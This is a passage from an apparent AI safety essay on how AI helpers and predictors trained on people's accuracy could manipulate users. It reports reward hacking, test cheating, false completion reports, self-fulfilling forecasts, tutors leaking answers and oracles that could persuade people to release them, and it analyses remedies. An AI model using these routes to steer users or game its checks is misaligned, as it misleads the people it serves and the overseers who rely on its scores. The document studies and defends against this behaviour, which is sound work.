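The mix of questions also affects the predictor's loss. With 60 hard and 40 easy questions, its average loss is 0.186 even if it knows everyone's chances exactly. Teaching people to get 60% of the hard questions right lowers the loss only to 0.180, while making 90% of the questions easy lowers it to 0.106. Teaching alone would match that only if people got about 87% of the hard questions right. A developer watching the score might wrongly conclude that the predictor had become much better at forecasting people.

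How serious this is depends on how the predictor could influence anyone. In the simplest design, it only scores help that a separate helper produces, and the helper learns to produce whatever gets the highest predicted accuracy. That design gives some protection. Suppose honest help would bring Ana to 60% and misleading help would bring her down to 5%. To get the helper to choose the misleading version, the predictor would have to forecast at least 60% for it. Its expected loss would then be

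(0.60 − 0.05)² + 0.0475 = 0.35

compared with 0.24 for an honest forecast about the honest help. The predictor would lose by making people reliably wrong, because it would have to misstate their chances to do so.

The protection weakens if one network does both jobs. Suppose its reward is Ana's accuracy minus twice the forecasting loss, or p − 2p(1 − p). The reward is still highest at p = 1, where Ana is always right, but below p = 0.25 it rises as p falls. If the network confuses Ana so that her chance of being right on a question drops from 20% to 10%, the reward improves from −0.12 to −0.08. Training in small steps could therefore make her less accurate on the questions she already finds hardest. If forecasting gets no more weight than accuracy, the reward never falls as Ana improves, but the network would still gain from easier questions.

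### Self-fulfilling predictions

The predictor's forecasts can also influence Ana if she sees them. A student may give up early on a problem if she hears that people like her rarely solve that kind, or keep trying if she hears that they often do.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so the guarantee doesn't cover such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Predictions that influence their outcomes are called performative. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models experts who make such predictions about yes-or-no events, and shows that strictly proper rules can reward them for manipulating the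 world.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give a general account of what goes wrong. They call a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. If telling Ana that she has a 60% chance leaves her with a 60% chance, then 60% is a fixed point. A forecaster who wants the best score does not, in general, choose a fixed point, even though any other prediction is inaccurate by the forecaster's own beliefs.

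To see why, let s be the forecast that Ana hears and f(s) her actual chance of being right after hearing it. The slope f′(s) measures how strongly the forecast moves her chance. In the supplement to their paper, Oesterheld and colleagues derive a condition that the best-scoring forecast must meet, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, it reduces to

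s − f(s) = f′(s) · (s − ½)

The left side is the gap between the forecast and the truth. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. Otherwise, if a higher forecast improves Ana's chances, the best-scoring forecast is further from 50% than the truth is.

Suppose that each 10-point increase in the forecast raises Ana's chance by 4 points, with

f(s) = 0.36 + 0.4s

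A forecast of 60% is then accurate, because it leaves Ana with a 60% chance of answering correctly, and its expected loss is 0.24. But a forecast of 80% scores best. It raises her actual chance to 68%, which makes it 12 points too high, and its expected loss is 0.232. Her result is now slightly easier to predict, which lowers the expected loss by more than the 12-point error raises it.

On a harder question, where f(s) = 0.24 + 0.4s, the honest forecast is 40%. The predictor scores best by forecasting 20%, which discourages Ana and lowers her chance to 32%, again for a loss of 0.232. On the first question, it gained by encouraging her instead.

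The predictor gains only 0.008 in each case, so the pressure from training might be weak. But the error is large, and anyone who used the 80% forecast as a reward would credit the help with 12 points of accuracy that it did not produce. The problem would be worse if the forecast influenced Ana more strongly. If each 10-point increase in the forecast raised her chance by more than 5 points, the best-scoring forecast would be either 0% or 100%.

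Sometimes any of several predictions would come true if it were made. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices as predicted. Rubi and Johannes also mention prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person seem desirable and a low one makes people suspect a hidden flaw, and either could influence who gets in touch.

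Something similar could happen to Ana with a multiple-choice problem with ten options. Suppose she works through the problem if she hears a forecast above 50%, which gives her a 90% chance of getting it right, and picks an option at random if she hears a lower one, which gives her a 10% chance. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be accurate, and both have an expected loss of 0.09. Scoring the predictor on accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose the forecast that is better for her.

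Rubi and Johannes worry about an extreme version of this. Human life is hard to predict, so a sufficiently powerful system trained to predict it accurately might find that the most predictable worlds are those where everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile AI. The system would need far more influence than a performance predictor needs. In milder versions, a forecast makes people more predictable by encouraging or discouraging them, which can happen whenever people take the forecasts seriously.

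### Would a weak system find teaching easier?

The post's author defended using such systems in the short term by arguing that it may be very hard for them to make the world more predictable. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about outcomes. A helper that talks to a few hundred test participants cannot influence a central bank, but it can easily teach those participants something.

The author's comparison between teaching and changing the world is a weaker answer to the worry about which questions people ask. Suggesting an easier follow-up question doesn't require any power over the world, only a user who is willing to take suggestions. The relevant comparison for this kind of steering is between teaching people to answer hard questions and getting them to ask easier ones. In the example with 100 questions, a helper that struggled to raise accuracy on hard questions by 10 points might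 easily get people to replace 15 of those questions with easier ones, and the reward would be the same.

The defence also assumes that teaching remains easier than shifting the mix of questions throughout training. This may well be true early on, when simple explanations would help many people. Later the easy improvements run out, and each further point on the hard questions takes more work. Replacing a hard question with an easy one still adds 0.4 points, as long as people's accuracy on each kind stays the same. A developer who saw only good teaching in the first weeks of training therefore couldn't assume that it would continue.

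A helper that has little influence in any one conversation may have a lot across a million of them, just as traders who all expect a price to rise can together push it up. The argument from weakness is therefore most convincing for a system that has limited reach as well as limited ability, and that can't change the mix of questions it is trained on.

### Systems that ignore consequences

The reader who raised the problem thought that a system would be safer if it did not choose its outputs for their consequences and was not rewarded for those consequences in training. But by the reader's definition, a helper is always an agent, because its reward depends on what Ana answers after reading its output. A helper that ignored its effect on people could not learn what helps them. This solution therefore suits the predictor better.

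Much depends on how the developer trains it. In the example where the honest forecast was 60%, the predictor's expected loss changes with its forecast at the rate

2(s − f(s)) + f′(s) · (1 − 2s)

The first part is the usual pressure to match the truth. The second comes from the forecast's influence on Ana and makes 80% score better than 60%. Ordinary supervised learning compares a forecast with a recorded result and treats that result as fixed, so its updates contain only the first part. Reinforcement learning with the forecasting score as the reward includes both.

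A developer who repeatedly collected results and refitted the predictor to them would therefore end up near the honest forecast. If the predictor started at a forecast of 90%, Ana would be right 72% of the time. After the developer refitted it to forecast 72%, she would be right about 65% of the time, then 62% after the next refit, and the figure would settle at 60%.

This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but predictions can still be self-fulfilling. On the problem with ten options, a predictor that started at 55% would settle at 90%, and one that started at 45% would settle at 10%. The training favours neither result, so which one Ana gets depends on the starting point. Rubi and Johannes describe a related possibility in which an oracle ignores its own influence but still predicts a world that contains a copy of itself, and so could reach a fixed point by modelling what the copy would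 say. They consider this worrying but possibly safer than a system that selects among fixed points to serve a goal.

They also doubt that supervised training is enough to guarantee that a system will ignore its own influence. They consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which its predictions never affected anything. A system that forecasts what will happen given that people see its prediction would do as well on this data as one that forecasts what would happen if they didn't. A performance predictor trained on old test results, from people who never saw a forecast, could likewise be either kind of system, and the difference would appear only once Ana started to read its forecasts. In their view, a system that completely ignores its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to make it more likely.

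A narrower property, myopia, would be enough to remove the helper's incentive to change the mix of questions. Here, a system is myopic if it considers only the current question and ignores any effect on later ones. A myopic helper would still try to influence Ana's answer but would gain nothing by influencing what she asks next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) includes the same property in its definition of a pure predictor, which makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. This is a starting assumption about the models the paper discusses, and it has an exception for a model that is predicting an agent who would behave differently. If a developer made a helper by asking a language model to imitate a tutor whose pay depends on exam results, the model might imitate a tutor who sticks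 to easy material.

Whether training produces a myopic helper depends partly on how much of a conversation each reward covers. Suppose Ana asks two questions in a row. If the helper explains the first one well, she has a 60% chance of getting it right, then moves on to another hard question and has a 60% chance on that too. If the helper instead spends half its answer recommending an easier topic, she has a 50% chance on the first question and a 90% chance on the second.

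| What the reward covers | Full explanation | Recommending an easier topic |
|---|---|---|
| The current question only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both questions | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Rewarding each answer separately favours the explanation, while rewarding the whole conversation favours the recommendation. Developers still have good reason to reward whole conversations, because an explanation may only help several questions later, and a helper trained on single answers has no incentive to prepare people for later questions.

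Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default. They are hopeful about this when a system's predictions don't affect which other questions people ask or how those turn out, but a helper in live conversation doesn't meet that condition. They also mention a hybrid, which they think unlikely, that is normally myopic but chooses between equally good predictions by their effect on other predictions. This would matter more in a helper than in an oracle, because there are usually many equally good ways to explain something to Ana. A slight preference for explanations that lead her to easier topics could change the mix of questions she asks without reducing accuracy on the current one.

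Myopia doesn't remove the incentive to influence outcomes, either. A helper that considers only the current question still gains if it can make Thursday's decision easier to predict, because that decision is the subject of the current question.

The developer can also reintroduce the incentive without changing the training. Suppose strictly myopic training produces two versions of a helper, and one happens to recommend easier topics. The developer tries both on live users, finds that average accuracy is 86% with the version that recommends easier topics and 72% with the other, and releases the version with the higher accuracy. The developer has then selected the version that changes the mix of questions, even though neither version chose its outputs for their effect on later questions.

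## What has happened when models were trained on people's performance?

None of the experiments below trained a helper on real people's accuracy. The closest one trained a tutor, rewarding it when a simulated student, played by another language model, solved a problem correctly. Others resemble the proposals only in that a system changed its own inputs or wrote the questions that another model had to answer. All of these experiments are only analogies for the proposals. They could not have shown a helper steering a real person's questions, because no trained system talked to people who were free to choose what to ask.

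### Learners that change their own inputs

A developer who tries several versions of a helper on live users and keeps the most accurate one may be selecting for a helper that steers its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, automated this kind of selection and measured its effect on simple learners. Their motivating case is a news site whose recommender is scored on predicting what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by learning readers' tastes or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

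One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Training counts only the current round's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a whole point in the next. A learner that considers only the current round should defect, and under ordinary training it did. Large populations often learned to cooperate under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better afterwards, so the procedure copied them, even though none had planned ahead.

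A second test gave the same result. The learner had to guess two random numbers that were both zero on average, so its best guess was zero for each. Guessing above 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but selection among many learners often produced ones that did.

Some learners failed the dilemma test even without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeats its last action, its estimates come mostly from cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation therefore ends up about as high as its estimate for defection. This suggests that rewarding a helper only for the current question may not be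 enough to make it myopic.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left. Selection increased the shift among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among less accurate ones. This fits the view that weak systems can more easily improve at their task than change it.

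The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change a learner made would benefit another learner instead. This worked well in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

This experiment is the closest to the worry about which questions people ask, because losing unpredictable readers raises a recommender's accuracy just as losing hard questions raises a helper's. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had built the site so that recommendations would change its audience. The experiment shows that a change in the training procedure can make a learner exploit such an effect, but not how large the effect would be with real people.

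### Models that write the questions

Self-play systems train a solver on problems written by a model, the proposer, instead of by people. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play both roles on programming puzzles, such as working out what a short program returns for a given input. Running the program supplies the answer key. If the solver succeeds on a share r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

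1 − r

unless r is exactly 0 or 1, in which case it is zero. Harder puzzles therefore earn more, up to the point where the solver may fail every time. If the solver makes eight attempts with a chance p of success on each, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which is highest when p is about 26%. With 32 attempts the best value of p falls to about 11%.

The method improved models that had already specialised in code, by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. In an independent study, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) collected 800 puzzles from different stages of training and had models attempt each one eight times. The later puzzles were harder, so the proposer had shifted the mix of questions towards those its reward favoured.

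Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the answer key. Their solver answers each maths question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p̂ of the answers agree with it, the proposer earns

1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. It falls to 0.2 when nine out of ten agree and to zero when all ten do.

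The proposer earns a reward when the solver's answers are inconsistent, which can happen because a question is hard or badly worded. This reward also does not detect confident mistakes. If the solver answered "three" all ten times to the rolling circle puzzle, where the correct answer is four, the proposer would earn nothing. A filter that keeps only questions with three to seven matching answers would then discard the question, so nothing in the loop would correct the mistake.

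The majority answers became less accurate as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that the share judged correct by a much stronger model dropped from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. The solver's performance also eventually declined at every model size Huang and colleagues tried. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was at its best after one round, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before it got worse. Wrong answers in the training data are a plausible cause, though other things also changed from round to round.

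Before that decline, solvers scored 1.5 to 4.9 points higher on maths when a trained proposer wrote the questions than when an untrained one did. Without the penalty for repetition, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8, and without the filter, its general reasoning average fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But the reward formula itself may have contributed little, since final accuracy fell by 2% when Chae and colleagues put R-Zero's formula into Absolute Zero.

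A proposer that also writes the answer key can easily cheat, because a wrong key makes any question look hard. The system in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) therefore gives the proposer no reward when the solver's success rate is too low, though this also rejects sound questions that are very hard. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) similarly rewards a programming problem only if the solver passes some but not all of its tests. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which is about training models to use tools, makes a more basic objection that R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, and a confusing problem may not teach it to use a tool.

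In these systems, a proposer is rewarded more when the solver fails more, up to a limit, while a helper is rewarded more when Ana succeeds. The experiments still show that a language model can learn to control how hard the questions are when its reward depends on it, and nothing in the method seems to require the reward to favour hard questions. The comparison is weaker on influence, because a proposer writes every question itself and a helper would have to get Ana to ask them.

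### Tutors trained on a student's success

The experiment that most resembles the proposals comes from education. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a simulated student, played by an 8-billion-parameter model that did not change during training. The two discussed a maths problem for up to 16 turns. The student then answered the problem several times with the conversation in view, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers.

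Without any other reward, the tutor learned to give the answer away. It did so in 89.5% of conversations, compared with 29.3% before training. The researchers therefore added judges, also language models, that read each conversation and could reject it for revealing the solution or for being unhelpful. The full reward is

student's share of correct answers − λ if any judge rejects the conversation

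where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose good hints would bring the student to 60% and telling it the answer would bring it to 100%. With no penalty, telling earns 1 and hinting earns 0.6. With λ = 0.75, telling earns only 0.25. In general, giving the answer away pays only if it raises the student's success rate by more than λ, provided the judges notice.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave the answer away |
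|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judges only, no reward for success | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

With λ = 0.75, the tutor raised the student's success rate by more than twice as much as the untrained model did, and gave the answer away about a third as often. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding a student's accuracy can improve the help itself. A tutor trained only on the judges' opinion rarely revealed an answer but didn't help much.

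The penalty made training depend partly on whether the judges noticed tutors giving away answers. With λ = 1, a tutor can never gain reward by giving away the answer if a judge notices, yet a separate model detected this in 18.4% of conversations. The training judges may have missed some of these cases, or training may not have eliminated the behavior. Tutors trained with a low penalty also gave away part of the solution, for example by leaving the student a final step like "2 + 3 = ?", which a judge that looks only for the complete answer could miss.

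Whether this counts as failure depends on what the help is for. A maths student who copies an answer has learned nothing. If the advice to "say yes" is correct, it may be all Ana needs, though it gives her no practice at noticing when the helper is wrong.

The experiment leaves out the most troublesome parts of the proposals. The set of problems was fixed, so the tutor could not steer the student towards easier ones, and the reward came from the student's actual answers rather than a forecast of them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one simulated student and did not check the results on real students. They also point out that true learning shows up in a later test on new material. If the reward depended on such a test, the tutor would gain nothing by giving away the answer to the current problem, but the reward would arrive much later.

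### Training on approval instead

In Wen and colleagues' experiment on human feedback, by contrast, the reward came from what evaluators would accept, and training raised approval far more than correctness. Later researchers found flaws in the experiment's code, but those flaws concern the reading-comprehension task. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues report that models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

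The tutor and the programmer both took shortcuts. The tutor was rewarded only if the student ended up with the correct answer, so its shortcut made the student dependent but not mistaken, whereas the programmer's programs misled evaluators. But rewarding accuracy removes the incentive to deceive only to the extent that the answer key is complete. If a developer used the evaluators' own tests as the key for a program, a helper that persuaded Ana to accept one of these programs would receive full reward.

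Later evidence on approval is mixed. Accuracy rose during training in the repaired experiment, but GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that rewarded users' approval. More recent models also misreport their work when they cannot do a task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) collects figures that developers published about impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that the behaviour exists but don't identify which part of training caused it.

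### Optimising against an estimate

In the tutor experiment, the researchers could test the simulated student as often as they liked. A developer working with people would have to rely on a performance predictor instead. Training would then favour any kind of help when the predictor overestimates how much it improves performance, even if the predictor is right on average.

Suppose a helper can write many explanations for Ana, which would bring her to 60% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The predictor's errors are independent of the explanations' quality, average zero and also have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the helper uses the explanation with the highest predicted accuracy, that explanation is probably better than average, but its predicted accuracy is probably too high. On average, half of its predicted advantage over 60% is real and half is error.

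These errors waste effort but do little harm, since Ana still does better as the helper searches harder. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 is misleading but very persuasive, so that the predictor estimates a 95% chance that Ana will be right when she would be right only 30% of the time.

| Explanations to choose from | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Chance of choosing a misleading one |
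|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | 79% | 65% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 45% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. When the helper chooses among 10 explanations, misleading ones hardly matter. When it chooses among 1,000, Ana would do better with an explanation picked at random, even though her predicted performance is higher than ever. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to keeping the best of 1,000 explanations, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common over many updates. The predictor could look excellent in an ordinary test, since random sampling would produce a misleading explanation only once in 1,000 tries.

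SOAR, a recent self-play method, trains a copy of the solver on a group of new questions, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for the rise in accuracy. This measures uplift directly, with a model in place of a person, but it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) built a version of SOAR in which every step required 16 additional training runs. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of the paper's own method took 95.

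The method replaces the measurement with an estimate. It calculates the directions in which a new question and a reference problem would each push the solver's parameters. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these directions, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite. When the proposer could not see the reference problems, the solver scored 1.5 points higher on programming and 2.7 points higher on maths than it did with Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty.

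In a theorem-proving version, the proposer could see its reference theorem and learned to copy it. After 75 rounds, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies, many of them identical except for the names. Under a reward for difficulty, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40. A copy scores well because training on it pushes the solver in almost exactly the same direction as training on the original. The estimate didn't account for novelty, so copies scored well even though the solver had already proved the original and had little to learn from them.

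The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original, so a theorem with 90% overlap keeps a tenth of its reward. They report that this suppressed the copying, although they ran each version only once. The error was easy to fix because anyone who looked at the theorems could see it. A performance predictor's mistakes about Ana would be harder to see, since finding them requires testing her.

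### Do mistakes collect where reviewers miss them?

In a paper AISI published in May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues extend this reasoning from learned scores to human reviewers. They examine plans to have AI systems research how to make later AI systems safe. Much of this research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train systems on people's approval of such work, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to catch.

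Suppose a typical paper contains ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes errors in the same proportions, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain. Reviewers who used to find ten errors in each paper would now find about two. They could conclude that the research is five times more reliable, although the number of errors has only halved.

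In this example, training improves the research but makes reviewers think it is much better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues go further, claiming that continued training could make errors progressively harder to spot, and that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research. They argue that this could also happen because AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to look for, and can produce more work than people have time to check. In most fields, later results would expose such mistakes, but here the first sign could be the release of a dangerous system.

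The paper supports all of this with argument alone. It does not compare the errors that reviewers miss before and after training. The argument also depends on the flaws in people's judgement being systematic, because if reviewers missed errors at random, training would have no particular kind of error to preserve.

A later experiment gives some reason for optimism about research whose results are easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems could reduce known kinds of misbehaviour in models. The experiment covered ten kinds, all of which public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper cautions, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, so the experiment doesn't settle the disagreement.

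The argument could also apply to predicted accuracy, where the answer key and the performance predictor take the reviewers' place. A helper's remaining mistakes would then tend to be on questions where the key is wrong or the predictor overestimates people's accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could be adapted to look for such mistakes. One team would prompt an AI system to hide errors in research papers, another would try to find them with AI assistance, and the researchers would record which kinds of error the second team missed.

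## How can a model be kept from shaping its own test?

A helper can raise its score by changing which questions people ask, and a performance predictor can raise its score by changing how well people perform. Each remedy below blocks one of these routes. The evidence is mostly by analogy, because the experiments trained systems that write code, assess loans, recommend articles or make forecasts, and none trained a helper on people's accuracy.

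### Sealed questions

The simplest remedy is to draw the test questions before the helper does anything and hide them from the helper. Then nothing the helper tells Ana can change which questions she gets.

The table shows what happens to average accuracy if the developer draws the questions in advance from the earlier mix of 60 hard and 40 easy questions.

| What the helper does | People choose the questions | Sealed questions |
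|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Teaches | 72% | 72% |
| Changes the mix | 86% | 66% |
| Both | 87% | 72% |

Steering now earns nothing, and the helper's whole gain comes from teaching.

It also matters when the developer reveals the questions. If Ana and the helper see each question as she starts work on it, the helper can explain that question or tell her the answer. If the questions stay hidden until the conversation is over, telling her to "say yes" is useless, and the helper has to teach her something that applies to questions it hasn't seen. But this measures how much Ana learned, and a developer may want a system that helps her with the question in front of her.

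Hiding the questions also weakens the signal. Suppose a conversation about interest rates is relevant to only 5 of every 100 sealed questions, and raises Ana's accuracy on those by 12 points. Her overall accuracy rises by 0.6 points. To detect that with a margin of two standard errors, a developer would need about 50,000 answers with help and 50,000 without. Testing her only on interest rates would take far fewer answers, but the helper could then influence the topic of the test by influencing the conversation.

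Sealing the tests also doesn't prevent narrow preparation, because over many rounds of training a helper can learn what they usually contain without seeing any in advance. Suppose half of the test's hard questions are about interest rates, compared with a fifth of the hard questions people have in real life. Suppose also that drilling people on interest rates raises their accuracy on those questions from 50% to 75% but doesn't change their accuracy on the rest.

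| What the helper does | Average on the sealed test | Average on people's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches generally | 72% | 72% |
| Drills people on interest rates | 73.5% | 69% |

Training would favour a helper that drills people on the test questions. Replacing the questions often would reduce this problem, but the new ones would have to come from people who haven't used the helper, and such people become harder to find as more people use it.

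### A separate question-setter

A developer can't use a fixed set of questions to search for a particular helper's weaknesses, but could have a second system choose the questions instead. The second system, not the helper, then controls the mix of questions, so the result depends on what the developer rewards that system for.

The next table compares three possible rewards, using the figures from the earlier examples. It adds questions about how a coin will land, which people get right half the time with or without help. The assumed accuracy of experts is 85% on the hard questions, 95% on the easy ones and 98% on the trivia.

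| What the setter is rewarded for (in points) | Hard | Easy | Trivia | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's mistakes with help | 40 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Uplift | 10 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Experts' accuracy minus people's accuracy with help | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

If a model sets the test questions and is rewarded for people's mistakes, it will ask about coin tosses, where no helper could improve their answers. It will ask trivia if the reward is instead for how much help improves people's answers. Rewarding the gap in performance between experts and people with help works best, because it favours questions that experts can answer but the helper has failed to explain.

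One drawback is that experts have to answer the questions too. There is also a serious problem if the experts wrote the answer key. On a question that the experts get wrong and Ana gets right, they might match the key 90% of the time and she might match it 10% of the time. This 80-point gap is larger than any other in the last row, so the setter would tend to fill the test with the experts' mistakes, and the helper would learn to teach those mistakes.

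The developer could also have two helpers compete, each with its own student. Each helper chooses questions for both students, and its score is its own student's accuracy minus the other's. Asking about coin tosses then gains a helper nothing, because both students do equally badly. But a helper could teach its student an obscure fact and then ask about it, which would score 85 points with the earlier trivia figures. The developer could limit this by drawing the topics before either helper starts teaching.

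### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a more radical separation between a system's answer and its score. As a worst case, they assume the system is extremely intelligent and could persuade people to release it if they read the right message. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

It works as follows. The developer asks the oracle to predict some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value of F and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S. The rest of the time, the developer shuts the oracle down with zero reward before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is therefore

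I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when there are readers. And since an unread answer cannot affect F, the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules applies again. The best answer is the value the oracle would expect F to have if nobody read its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned to predict 6, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those people read. The drawback of the design is that its accurate answers describe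 a slightly different world, one in which nobody reads the prediction.

The design could suit a performance predictor. In an earlier example, Ana's chance of being right after hearing a forecast s was 0.36 + 0.4s, and the predictor scored best with an exaggerated forecast of 80%. Suppose Ana is right 52% of the time when she hears no forecast, and the developer hides one forecast in a hundred from her and scores only the hidden ones. The best-scoring forecast is then 52%. The predictor no longer gains by exaggerating, but its forecast is still inaccurate when Ana hears it, because she would then be right about 57% of the time.

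Scoring only one forecast in a hundred wastes most of the results. If Ana doesn't need to see the forecasts, a developer can hide all of them and score all of them. But the hiding has to be thorough. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure and reading its answer. The first oracle's forecast might account for this, and would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

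A helper can't work this way, because its score depends on someone reading its help. If nobody reads an explanation, Ana's accuracy is a(q, 0) whatever the explanation contains, so every explanation earns the same reward and the helper learns nothing. After an erasure, a developer could show the help to a simulated human and hide it from real people. That would keep the help from affecting the world, but the helper would learn what works on the simulated human.

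Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, suits a helper better. It chooses its answer from a short list that its designers believe is safe. A helper could choose from ten explanations that people have checked, none of which recommends an easier topic. One drawback is that someone has to write and check the explanations. Another is that safe messages can combine into an unsafe one. For example, if five bits are safe but ten are not, two oracles that each send five bits can together send any of 1,024 ten-bit messages.

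### Can one answer affect the next question?

For this reason, the low-bandwidth design also requires the oracle to be episodic, which means it must be myopic, in the sense described earlier, and must receive its reward before anyone asks it another question. Commenters on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a LessWrong post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, disagreed about how much protection this gives.

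Evan Hubinger suggested that after each erasure, a person should answer the original question while consulting the oracle on smaller questions. A program would then score the oracle's hidden answer by how closely it matched the person's. This makes the oracle partly a helper, since the person reads some of what it writes. Another commenter worried that the oracle would shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict.

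Paul Christiano replied that this would not happen if each answer earned reward only for its own question. An oracle that tried to do well across several questions would be a problem anyway, because it could use one answer to get an easier question next. The commenter still thought it safer to ask questions in sequence, because manipulation could then change which question came next but could not improve the oracle's performance on any particular question. Christiano pointed out that an answer can affect both the next question and that question's correct answer.

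The commenter first assumed that each question would come with a full history of earlier answers, so an earlier manipulation could not make the question any easier. The commenter then conceded that an oracle might falsify that history. Ana's helper could influence both what she asks next and how Thursday's decision turns out.

Christiano also objected to the way everyone was arguing, because showing that manipulation earns no reward doesn't show that training will produce a model that doesn't manipulate. He thought people should ask which model training would select. Hubinger made the related point that a system that pursues reward only for its current answer and one that also pursues reward for its copies could behave almost identically in training. An episodic reward therefore removes a reason to manipulate, but a developer still has to check what the trained helper does.

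### Scoring a helper as if the questions had not changed

Developers can't seal the questions when people are using the helper to answer their own. They can instead try to remove the effect of steering from the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to do this. The paper uses the term "delicate" for a part of a system's environment if it is hard to say what that part should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are an example, and the mix of questions people ask seems to qualify too, since nobody can write down the right mix.

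Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed the way it would have without the system's influence. For a helper, that means weighting people's accuracy by the natural distribution:

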